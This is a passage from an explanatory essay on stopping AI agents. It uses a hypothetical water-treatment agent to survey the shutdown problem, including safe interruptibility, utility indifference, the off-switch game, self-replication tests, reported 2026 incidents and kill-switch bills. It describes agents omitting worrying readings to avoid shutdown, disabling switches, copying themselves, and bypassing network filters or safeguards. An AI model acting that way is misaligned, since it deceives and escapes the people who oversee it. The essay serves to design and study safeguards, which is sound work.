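Partial stops reduce this damage. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that operators should be able to revoke access to one system without affecting any other. At the waterworks, an operator could freeze the dose and leave the agent in charge of pump speed, or let the agent recommend settings but not send them. But a partial stop works only if someone knows which part is at fault. If nobody knows, the operator should order the full handover.

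The security company Check Point, quoted in ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*, warns that stop mechanisms that interrupt work too easily lead users to find ways around them.

Requiring two people to activate a stop protects against one person who is malicious or deceived, but it makes the stop slower and less reliable. If each person can be reached in time on 90% of occasions, both can be reached on only 81%. Ordinary machine practice favours a single person, and Kollmorgen's *stop and emergency stop function* describes an emergency stop as something one person triggers by hand. Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx says in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* that someone has to be able to stop AI agents "without a meeting".

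It is better to match the number of people who must approve an action to the harm a wrong decision would do. One person can order a handover, because a mistaken one wastes only a little electricity. Two people must agree to a manual plant shutdown, because a mistaken one could leave the town without water by evening. Two people should also agree to restart an agent that has broken its limits. Separate keys support this arrangement, because if the handover key can't restart the agent, shut down the plant or sign a new version, someone who steals it can only put the plant on conventional automation.

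A heartbeat protects against an attacker who disables the monitor, because the plant hands over to its conventional automation when the signal stops. It also makes a false stop easier to cause, since anyone who can cut the cable can trigger one. At the waterworks the heartbeat is still worth having as long as the conventional automation is in good order. If that automation runs on an unpatched computer from 2003, an attacker may trigger the handover to reach a weaker target. False stops are a much more serious problem for an organisation with no fallback, which should build one before it builds the switch.

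### A specification for the waterworks

In October 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, and two other federal agencies published voluntary practices for organisations that train and test very capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices call for shutdown policies covering unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that go down or show signs of tampering. These triggers fit the water plant well, though utilities aren't the main audience for the practices.

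| Trigger | Action | Safe state | Maximum delay | Who resets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An operator presses the button, for any reason | The controllers discard the agent's settings and the relay breaks the channel | Handover | 1 second | The shift supervisor, after recording the reason |
| The gate receives no valid permission for 10 seconds | As above | Handover | 11 seconds from the last permission | An operator, once somebody has found the cause |
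| Chlorine at any sampling point stays out of range for 15 minutes | As above; an engineer then restores the previous version | Handover until that version starts | 1 second after the 15 minutes | The engineer who signs new versions |
| The agent tries a blocked connection, or a protected file or log changes without approval | As above; firewalls also isolate the agent zone, and the server disables schedules, revokes credentials and freezes processes | Handover, with the agent's files and memory kept for investigators | 1 second for the channel, 10 seconds for the rest | The engineer and the plant manager together, after an independent check |
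| Two of the three safety analysers read above 3 milligrams per litre, or the conventional automation fails | The dosing pump loses power, the inlet closes, and the large pumps slow down and stop | Plant shutdown, with the town on the hilltop tank | 1 second for the dosing pump, 30 seconds for the rest | Two people at the plant, after testing the water by hand |

The shutdown in the last row must not depend on any of the other rows. The safety controller carries it out with its own sensors and wiring, even if the relay has stuck and the agent is still sending messages. Two people at the plant can also order it by hand.

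Resetting a stop should make a restart possible but not trigger one. If releasing the button restarted the agent, an operator could accidentally restart a system that nobody had examined. Under the October practices, operators should confirm before a restart that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all work. Lu adds a review of any saved state that the restarted system will use, which here means the agent's notes and scripts. If a bad rule in the notes caused the trouble, restarting with the same notes will cause it again.

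The engineer should review the triggers whenever the agent gains a new permission. The monitor's exact limits, like the trip settings, should be kept where the agent can't access them, because a handover probably lowers the agent's score for the week and so gives it an incentive to avoid one.

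## Check whether the system has reasons to resist being stopped

Suppose the waterworks agent expects a weekly score of 100 points if it runs until Sunday and 40 if the operators order a handover on Wednesday, and there is a 30% chance that they will. Its expected score is

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82

Leaving a worrying reading out of its report might cost 2 points but cut the chance of a stop to 10%:

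0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 38 = 92

A system that always picks the plan with the highest expected score will leave out a reading that would get it shut down, because being off scores worse than finishing the week's work. It doesn't need to fear death or want to live. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) borrows a line from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

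The relay breaks the channel without the agent's cooperation, but an operator has to decide to press the button, and the agent's reports affect that decision. So the utility has to examine the agent's incentives even with a hard stop.

An agent can also learn to avoid stops without reasoning about them. Suppose operators tend to order a handover when the agent writes in its notes that it doubts a reading. Weeks with a handover score badly, so the Sunday retraining makes the agent less likely to express doubt. After a few months it writes confident notes whatever the readings are, although nobody planned this.

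### How general the incentive is

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues that an agent has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown under almost any utility function. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) replies that this conclusion requires further assumptions about the agent's goals. An agent may have many goals, and some, such as respect for people's wishes, could count against staying on. A catastrophe would also set back many goals, which gives the agent a reason to let people prevent one.

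*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises a well-known formal argument by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues that agents tend to avoid shutdown. One of its objections is that a result about most possible value functions is weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave, since developers don't pick value functions at random.

These are good objections to the claim that every advanced AI will resist shutdown, but they are less reassuring at the waterworks, where the objective covers chlorine, pressure and cost but not respect for operators. The language model may have learned some of that respect before the utility bought it, but the weekly retraining doesn't reward such respect. Some current models have interfered with shutdown in tests, though researchers dispute whether the cause was real resistance or unclear instructions.

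### Interruptions and the learning rule

An interruption can distort what a system learns even if its objective is correct. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong imagine a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. If we ignore the walk outside, carrying boxes now earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owners interrupted it to protect it from the rain.

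Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Many learning programs keep a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, the program moves the estimate towards a target. In Q-learning the target is

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum runs over all the actions available there, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In another method, Sarsa, the target is

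r + γ × Q(s′, the action actually taken)

If an operator interrupts the system in state s′, the operator forces an action on it. Sarsa uses that forced action in its update, so a poor result lowers its estimate of the action that led to s′. Q-learning uses the best action available in s′ instead, so the interruption doesn't lower its estimate.

Orseau and Armstrong prove the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning with a small example. A system can stay in one place for a reward of 0.9 per step, or move to a second place where the reward is 1 per step but operators can interrupt it. An interruption gives no reward and sends the system back. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, staying is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Moving is worth 2 without interruptions, but less than 1.75 if operators interrupt at least half the time. Sarsa learns to stay where nobody can interrupt it, while Q-learning still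 learns to move.

A small change corrects Sarsa. When an operator interrupts, the program calculates its learning target from an action the system's own policy would have chosen, instead of the forced one. Orseau and Armstrong prove that this version, like Q-learning, is "safely interruptible". In the long run it behaves as if nobody would interrupt it again, so it doesn't learn to prevent interruptions or to seek them. They prove a similar result for an idealised agent that no real computer could run, which learns to act optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. This is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent learner must resist its off switch.

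The guarantees come with demanding conditions. The program must try every action in every situation again and again without limit, which no utility would allow with chlorine. Interruptions also can't be certain from the start, because a system that operators always stop at the same point never learns what lies beyond it. In one of the schedules that Orseau and Armstrong allow, the chance that the system obeys a stop signal at step t is

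θ = 1 − c / ln t

for a constant c of at most 1. If c is 1 and the agent takes one step every 15 minutes, it would still have about a 10% chance of ignoring the signal at any given step after a year, and about 7% after 28 years. A smaller c means fewer ignored signals but slower learning. A relay obeys every time, so the proof doesn't strictly cover it.

It may not cover the waterworks agent's way of learning either. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether "policy-search" methods, which adjust behaviour directly without needing a table of values, can easily be made safe in this way. Developers mostly use such methods to train language models by reward. The utility also can't solve the problem by deleting the interrupted weeks from the training records, because this is likely to introduce its own bias, as Orseau and Armstrong note.

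Safe interruptibility is a property of the update rule, and the agent has no reason to preserve it. If the agent could edit its training program and found that another rule earned it more reward, it would have an incentive to switch. The property therefore lasts only while the agent cannot edit that program.

### Paying the agent to accept a stop

Another approach changes the objective, so that being stopped is worth as much to the agent as carrying on. Soares and colleagues set out five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button:

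1. It shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they also obey the button.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal objective.

A fixed reward for shutting down fails because the agent gains by keeping people away from the shutdown button if the reward is too low, and by getting them to press it if the reward is too high. An agent that can't reach the button itself might do something harmful so that people will press it. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes the extreme case of an agent that gets zero reward at shutdown and negative reward everywhere else. This agent is fairly safe but not very useful, because it switches itself off as soon as it can.

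Soares and colleagues examine a more careful version called utility indifference, which builds on an idea of Stuart Armstrong's. Let U_N be the normal objective and U_S an objective that rewards a proper shutdown. The agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where a is the action it took beforehand and

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

The term f makes up for the points the agent loses by stopping. If the waterworks agent expects 100 points from a normal week and 20 from a shutdown, f is 80, so the agent expects 100 either way. It then won't give up even one point of its normal score to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down properly after a press, because f doesn't depend on what the agent does from then on.

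This meets the first requirement but has two serious faults. One is that it rewards what Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose a fair coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin can expect 5. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] is 10, and so is the compensation after tails. The agent builds the arm because it then gets 10 either way. At the waterworks, such an agent would try to bring about a handover in every bad week so that it gets a good week's score.

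The other fault matters more for a self-adapting system. Suppose the agent can write scripts that check for the stop signal or scripts that ignore it. Checking makes a script run slightly slower, which lowers the score by a point. A script that ignores the signal would keep sending commands after a shutdown, which scores disastrously under U_S.

| | Scripts obey the stop | Scripts ignore the stop |
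|---|---|---|
| Normal score, if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown score, if somebody presses | 20 | −1,000 |
| Compensation f | 79 | 1,100 |
| Total, if somebody presses | 99 | 100 |

The compensation cancels out the disaster, so the agent chooses the scripts that ignore the stop. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how small the gain or how bad the shutdown. An agent with this objective would not accept "even the slightest inconvenience" to keep its shutdown behaviour when rewriting its own code. Part of the goal in Arbital's *Utility indifference* is that the system should want to preserve the switch even when it can modify itself, but this formula achieves the opposite.

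Armstrong's own version avoids the second fault, but it makes the agent act on false beliefs and accept bad gambles. This may be hard to avoid. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that an agent can't reliably satisfy a weak form of indifference to shutdown and also bet sensibly between options with the same chance of shutdown.

Soares and colleagues also see little promise in penalties for blocking the button or deceiving people. An agent with a reason to deceive would look for deceptions that the penalty's definition leaves out. They say that, similarly, the designer of a toaster that burns bread shouldn't add a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

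*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the negative result to agents that can tamper with their own reward. In its model, the agent gets zero reward forever after shutdown, while tampering gives it a constant reward more than twice the best ordinary one. No single reward that an agent adds up over time can meet all five requirements in every environment of this kind. The paper proposes several rewards in a strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only when the options are equal on safety. This looks more promising than a compensating term because no gain at the task can outweigh a safety rule, but somebody still has to write the safety rewards correctly. The waterworks also has an easier partial defence, since its agent can't edit the scoring program.

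### An agent that is unsure of its objective

Soares and colleagues tried to make the agent indifferent to the switch, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a reason the agent might have to keep it. In their off-switch game, a robot serves a person but has incomplete information about what that person values. The robot can act at once and bypass the switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

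Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Switching off is worth 0, and acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person allows the good actions and stops the harmful ones. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone, so it has no reason to disable it.

People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

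0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. In general, a robot that is at least 50% confident in its action gains by waiting only if the person's error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong.

| Robot's confidence | Act at once | Wait for a faultless person | Wait for a person who errs 5% of the time | Error rate above which waiting loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
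| 0.60 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 1% |

A system that keeps learning moves down this table. If each week's evidence doubles the odds that its judgement is right, its confidence rises from 60% to 96% in four weeks. At the start, it does much better by waiting for an operator who errs once in 20 decisions. By the fourth week, it does better by its own estimate if it bypasses the operator. The learning its makers intended is enough to cause this, without hostility or any change to its objective.

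A fixed error rate is harsh on the operators, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this, and describe the robot's belief by a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is then

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the chance that the person allows an action worth U, and its slope π′ measures how well the person tells good actions from bad. Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term shrinks as the robot becomes certain, so the conclusion is the same. They think it would sometimes be right for a robot to ignore the person. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

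*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that some researchers regard an agent's ability to overrule a mistaken order as a feature, while others regard it as a bug. At the waterworks it is clearly a bug, because a mistaken handover wastes only a little electricity.

Designers could keep the robot artificially unsure, but it would then choose worse actions, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions to choose from. They also point out that their robot learns about the objective only from the person. A robot with another source could disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. The waterworks agent has other sources, namely chlorine readings, laboratory results and complaints from residents. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues add that the original calculation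 rests on unrealistic assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the person's errors. They replace it with a full game-theoretic analysis.

Unlike the compensating term, uncertainty gives the agent some reason to preserve the property. If the operator's judgement is worth 4 points, the agent should be willing to give up as much as 4 points to keep the switch working and to build successors that also consult the operator. But if the agent is 95% confident and the operator errs 4% of the time, that judgement is worth only 0.1 points, and the agent would give up the switch for any script that saved more than that.

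### Carey's objection: when the beliefs are wrong

People mostly need to stop a system when something has gone wrong inside it, and then its beliefs may be wrong too. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, builds small games around this problem. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a system learns what a person values from what the person does.

In Carey's games, the programmers have a 10% chance of making a sign error in the robot's reward function. In half of those cases, or 5% overall, the robot believes that an action is worth 54 when it is really worth −50. When the person orders a shutdown, the robot treats the order as a mistake and carries on, because it is sure that the action is good whatever the person values. These cases lower the person's average score by 2.5 points (0.05 × 50), and the person can never gain more than 2 points from the game,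 so they lose on average even with an off switch and the best possible instructions.

Carey then hard-codes the robot to obey the shutdown order. The person can now earn 1 point in the 90% of cases without an error and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But if the robot can avoid the situation in which people can stop it, the faulty version does so and the losses return. Compensating the robot for being stopped helps only if avoiding the switch has some downside for the robot. If avoiding it brings even a trivial benefit, such as being able to use the switch's parts for another job, the robot avoids it. By the same reasoning, the robot has no incentive to build the switch into its subagents.

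An error in the robot's starting beliefs would have the same effect as the sign error. A self-adapting system can pick up such errors long after its makers have checked it. Suppose the waterworks agent concludes from a stuck sensor's readings that high doses are harmless. When an operator objects, the agent has months of faulty records that support its conclusion.

Carey accepts the theorems about uncertain agents but calls them "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He prefers a stop that depends only on one small, verified module, because designers can't expect to get all of a system's beliefs and values right. The relay at the waterworks is such a module. If a utility has to choose, it should pick a working relay over an agent that has an incentive to accept correction.

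### No preference about when to stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes the shutdown problem as the engineering task of designing an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He also proved a theorem that shows why this is hard. Thorstad lists its six assumptions, most of which are standard rules of consistent choice. Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, and will press the button itself if it has the opposite preference.

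One of the assumptions is that the agent cares only about results and not about whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad uses the example of his dog to question whether such preferences lead to trouble. The dog would rather eat something foul than leave it, but drops it when asked. Similarly, an agent could prefer to keep running and still prefer to stop once somebody has asked. The example explains obeying a request better than it explains the temptation to prevent one, since a dog can also learn to eat where its owner isn't looking.

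Thornley's remedy is to train agents that have no preference between being stopped early and being stopped late. The agent should have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is the whole course of an agent's run and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent may prefer a good full-week run to a bad one, or a good run that ends on Wednesday to a bad one that ends on Wednesday, but it has no preference between any run that ends on Wednesday and any that lasts the full week.

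Having no preference differs from being indifferent. If a stop on Wednesday were worth one more point, an indifferent agent would choose it over a full week, but Thornley's agent would still have no preference. His earlier essay *The shutdown problem* calls this a preferential gap. It is an advantage over utility indifference, where the compensation has to balance exactly and stay balanced as the agent's prospects change.

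Thornley shows that POST, together with some further conditions, leads to an agent that ignores how likely each length is and only asks how well a plan does at each length. The waterworks agent might compare these two plans:

| Plan | Score if stopped on Wednesday | Score if it runs until Sunday | Chance of a stop on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 40 | 100 | 50% |
| Spend effort on preventing a stop | 38 | 98 | 10% |

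The expected score is 70 points for the first plan and 92 for the second, so an ordinary maximiser interferes with the button. Thornley's agent compares the plans at each length. The first plan is better by 2 points at both lengths, so the agent leaves the button alone, however much the second plan lowers the chance of a stop.

To train agents like this, Thornley and colleagues designed a reward called DReST. The agent repeats the same short task many times and gets less reward whenever it chooses a run length it has already chosen. If each repeat cuts the reward by 10%, the third run of the same length gets 81% of the full amount. The agent does best if it varies the length at random and performs as well as it can at each one. In their first experiments, simple agents learned to do both while collecting coins in gridworlds (small simulated mazes made of squares). Thorstad also discusses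 gridworld results that Cullen and colleagues published in 2026. These experiments are a reasonable proof of concept, but results from a maze of a few dozen squares are weak evidence about how a language model would behave when running a plant.

Thorstad mainly objects that such remedies carry a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance. One source of this loss is that an agent that ignores the probabilities of different run lengths has no reason to prevent an accident whose only effect is to end its run early. For example, it wouldn't give up a point to keep its server's backup battery charged. The waterworks could still operate because it has conventional automation to fall back on, but a spacecraft might not have any.

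The proposal also relies on interference lowering the agent's score. If switching off the monitor freed some computing power and raised the score at every length, the agent would switch it off for that reason alone, much as Carey's robot reused the parts of its switch. Successors are another weak point. If the agent's preferences cover what happens to the plant after its own shutdown, it could have a reason to leave behind a script that keeps the pumps at its chosen speed, because the script would improve the result of a Wednesday stop.

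Retraining could remove the property altogether. The waterworks' weekly score doesn't penalise repeated lengths, and full weeks earn more points than short ones. Training on that score would therefore tend to create a preference for full weeks, even in a model that had none when the utility bought it, so a vendor's certificate for Π₀ is weak evidence that Π₅₂ still has the property.

### What the utility can do each week

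None of these methods gives a self-adapting agent a dependable reason to stay correctable. The utility therefore has to keep the agent correctable from outside, and it can start with how it scores a handover.

If hours under handover score nothing, retraining will favour whatever prevents handovers. If they earn the agent's usual average of, say, 14 points a day, a handover becomes attractive in a week heading for 5 points a day, because three days of handover would bring 42 points instead of 15. A better rule is to have a separate program predict, at the moment of the handover, what the agent would have earned from then on, and to give the agent that score. Soares and colleagues note that in realistic settings the compensation has to follow the agent's situation step by step, which this rule does roughly. The readings that led to the handover must still count against the agent, because otherwise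 an overdose would not lower its score once somebody had stopped it.

The engineer can also test whether each candidate behaves differently when it expects to be stopped. In the simulation, two copies of the candidate get identical readings, but one reads in its shift notes that a handover is unlikely this week, and the other reads that it is almost certain. Both copies should choose the same doses and pump speeds and, most importantly, write the same reports. If the second copy mentions fewer problems, the engineer should reject the candidate. Some differences are legitimate, such as finishing a maintenance job before a planned stop. Orseau and Armstrong say that an agent with notice of an interruption should prepare for it, and that this may need a completely different solution from theirs.

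Shutdown tests look more natural if they are built from the agent's real work. *ShutdownMod* (2026) aims to turn any trajectory into a shutdown evaluation, which would suit a utility with a year of logs. But a pass is limited evidence, because a trained system can appear to share its makers' aims in tests and pursue others elsewhere, as Wang and colleagues point out.

Even if the system passes, it may also have become harder to correct without having any reason to resist. Besides giving corrections less weight, it may have discarded distinctions that don't improve its score. The waterworks agent could stop distinguishing a low dose that operators accepted from one they objected to, if both earned the same score. Later corrections on that point would then have little effect. Wang and colleagues propose, as one remedy, a "plasticity reserve", a part of the model's adjustable capacity that people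 keep for corrections and ordinary retraining can't use. It would work whatever the agent's incentives are, but the weekly training program would have to leave it untouched in every copy of the agent, including any that the utility doesn't run.

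## Settle who may order a stop and how many copies it can reach

A stop reaches only the copies that someone has the authority and the means to halt. The relay at the waterworks stops one agent at one plant, but the agent's model may also be running for thousands of other customers, or on the computers of people who downloaded it.

| Case | Who can stop it | How | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
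| One operator's agent | The operator | Relay, credentials, power | Jobs already accepted by other machines, and spare copies on the operator's own computers |
| A model that its developer serves to many customers | The developer, by its own choice or on a government's order | It refuses requests from one account or from all of them | Customers' scripts and schedules, and any other model their harnesses switch to |
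| Downloaded weights | Each person who runs them, or the company that rents out the computer | Deleting the files or closing the account | Every copy whose holder refuses or can't be found |
| Copies the system made itself | The owner of each computer, once somebody has found the copy | As above, or blocking the network traffic | The copies nobody has found |

Even in the simplest case, the operator may have more copies than it remembers. The utility could have one version in charge of the plant, a candidate in its week without authority, another candidate on the test computer, and a dozen old versions on disk. A handover removes the first version's control of the plant but leaves the two candidates running. If the agent has tried to change a protected file, the engineer should stop all three running versions, because they probably learned from the same records.

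A developer that serves the model from its own computers can stop every customer's agent at once by refusing their requests. The customers' harnesses keep running, though, and some automatically switch to another company's model when the first stops responding. This fallback keeps a service going through an outage, but it also lets an agent with a bad rule in its notes continue with a different model. The utility should switch off any such fallback for the pumps.

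A developer can delete model weights from its own site, but nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. If 10,000 people hold the weights and 99% of them delete the file when asked, 100 people still have it, and they may be the ones with the worst reasons for keeping it. A utility might still prefer to run the weights itself so that no distant company or official can take its agent away, but it would then lose the developer's stop as a safeguard.

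### Copies that a system makes of itself

An agent can copy itself in two ways. It can copy its harness, notes and scripts, which are small text files, and keep calling the developer's model with a stolen password. The developer can stop that copy by cancelling the password. Or it can copy the model's weights as well, and then the copy needs nothing from the developer.

Published tests of whether AI models can copy themselves are less alarming than they first appear. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that one downloadable model made a working copy of itself in 50% of trials and another did so in 90%. But the models already had access to their own weights, and nobody was trying to stop them.

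*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK's AISI, divided self-replication into 20 families of tasks, such as stealing weights, renting computers and staying hidden on them. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families. A 7% success rate on single attempts is enough to meet that standard. Claude met it in nine families when AISI counted only the hardest versions of the tasks. Models at the time struggled with identity checks and with keeping a copy running for long. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, put success on its replication tests at about 60%, up from 5% in 2023.

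These models are now several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence of how far current ones would get. They also measure separate steps in test environments, where an agent doesn't have to do every step in a row against defenders who are looking for it. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch. These attempts are evidence of what a system is disposed to do, but they don't show whether a copy would survive.

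Whether people could clear up such copies depends on two rates. Suppose each copy makes m new ones a day and defenders then remove a fraction r of all copies. The number of copies is multiplied each day by

(1 + m) × (1 − r)

If the copies double daily (m = 1), defenders have to remove more than half of them every day to reduce their number. Starting from 1,000 copies, removing 75% a day leaves about one after ten days, while removing 40% leaves about 6,200. The formula overstates the defenders' chances because the copies that are easiest to find go first. It also understates their chances against a large model, which needs expensive processors, because the companies that own most of those can see who is using them. A small model that runs on an office computer would be much harder to find.

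The waterworks agent almost certainly can't escape through its narrow channel, but it also has an internet connection. Preventing a copy is better than trying to stop one later, so the utility can keep the weights on a machine that can't send large files out and set an alarm for any attempt to send them.

### What happened when companies stopped their models

The withdrawal of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 is the nearest thing to a test of the second case, in which a developer stops a served model on a government's order. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the US Commerce Department acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that let people use the model to identify security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. The department's export controls restricted only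 foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic restored the models.

The order shows that a government can get a leading model switched off for all its users, and that a company may be unable to carry out a narrower stop. American customers lost the models even though the order did not cover these customers. A developer that wants to cut off only one group has to build a way to tell the groups apart beforehand. The water utility should therefore ask its vendor whether it could suspend the general service and leave plant operators connected, and assume that it couldn't.

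The case does not answer the harder questions. Anthropic obeyed the order, it ran the models on computers it controlled or could give instructions to, and neither model did anything to prevent the suspension. Nobody had downloaded the weights. The export controls also concerned what people might do with the models, so officials never had to decide whether an AI system was out of control.

OpenAI's pauses in training tested something different, because they didn't interrupt any customer's service. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release, Axios reported on 18 August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

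The next stop was quicker and broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on internet addresses and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and by 25 September had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites, so the exact trigger is uncertain.

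These are decent evidence that a company will voluntarily interrupt expensive work, but much weaker evidence about emergency stops. The company chose when to pause and controlled the training runs. A pause in training also doesn't retrieve anything an agent has already sent out, and it lasts only as long as the company wants.

### The law in December 2026

No American law yet requires developers to be able to shut down their models, or gives an official a power designed for ordering a shutdown. Several proposals would change that, but they differ on who should decide.

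| Measure | Who may order the stop | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | The US Secretary of Homeland Security | After a "covered incident" | In a House committee in late November |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | When it judges a stop necessary | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September |
| California's recommendations | State officials | On compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing control | Not binding |
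| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people who oversee the system in use | When they judge a stop necessary | Law, but the duty applies only from December 2027 or August 2028 |

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. For the bill to apply, the computing power used to develop a system must be worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and the company that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The department would update both definitions every year. The bill exempts anyone who operates or offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

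A covered company would have to keep the ability to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it. The department must consider allowing gentler measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving a dependent service to a backup or an earlier version. It must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

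The secretary could order a company to act after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident has occurred. The company would carry out the order itself, and Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would get no direct access to its servers. The company would then have to preserve the weights and operating records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which officials would check. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. An appeals court could also review the order.

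Penalties reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that just met the $500 million revenue test would owe that amount in 25 days.

The definition of an incident includes sabotage of a shutdown instruction, hiding actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage. It also includes any case in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, with no minimum amount of harm. That is oddly broad, since a great many ordinary malfunctions might qualify. The definition is also oddly narrow, because it excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing".

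That exclusion could leave out the breach that prompted the bill. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. One of the models involved had also not been released, and the bill covers systems offered to third parties. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises both points. A lawyer could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had left it. But the bill gives no such definition for "other structured testing". Congress could settle the matter by excluding only events that stay inside the test.

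The bill also tells the department to consider how a company makes its weights available, but it doesn't say how the company could keep the ability to shut down a model once other people have downloaded it. The waterworks would have no duties under the bill because it sells no AI service, though an order to its vendor could leave it without its agent.

In late November the bill was still with the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before this Congress ends in early January, after which it would have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as eager to act on AI but lacking a clear plan.

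#### The Senate, California and Europe

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and let the developer decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul objected, so the Senate has never voted on the merits of the idea. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy said another study would only cause delay.

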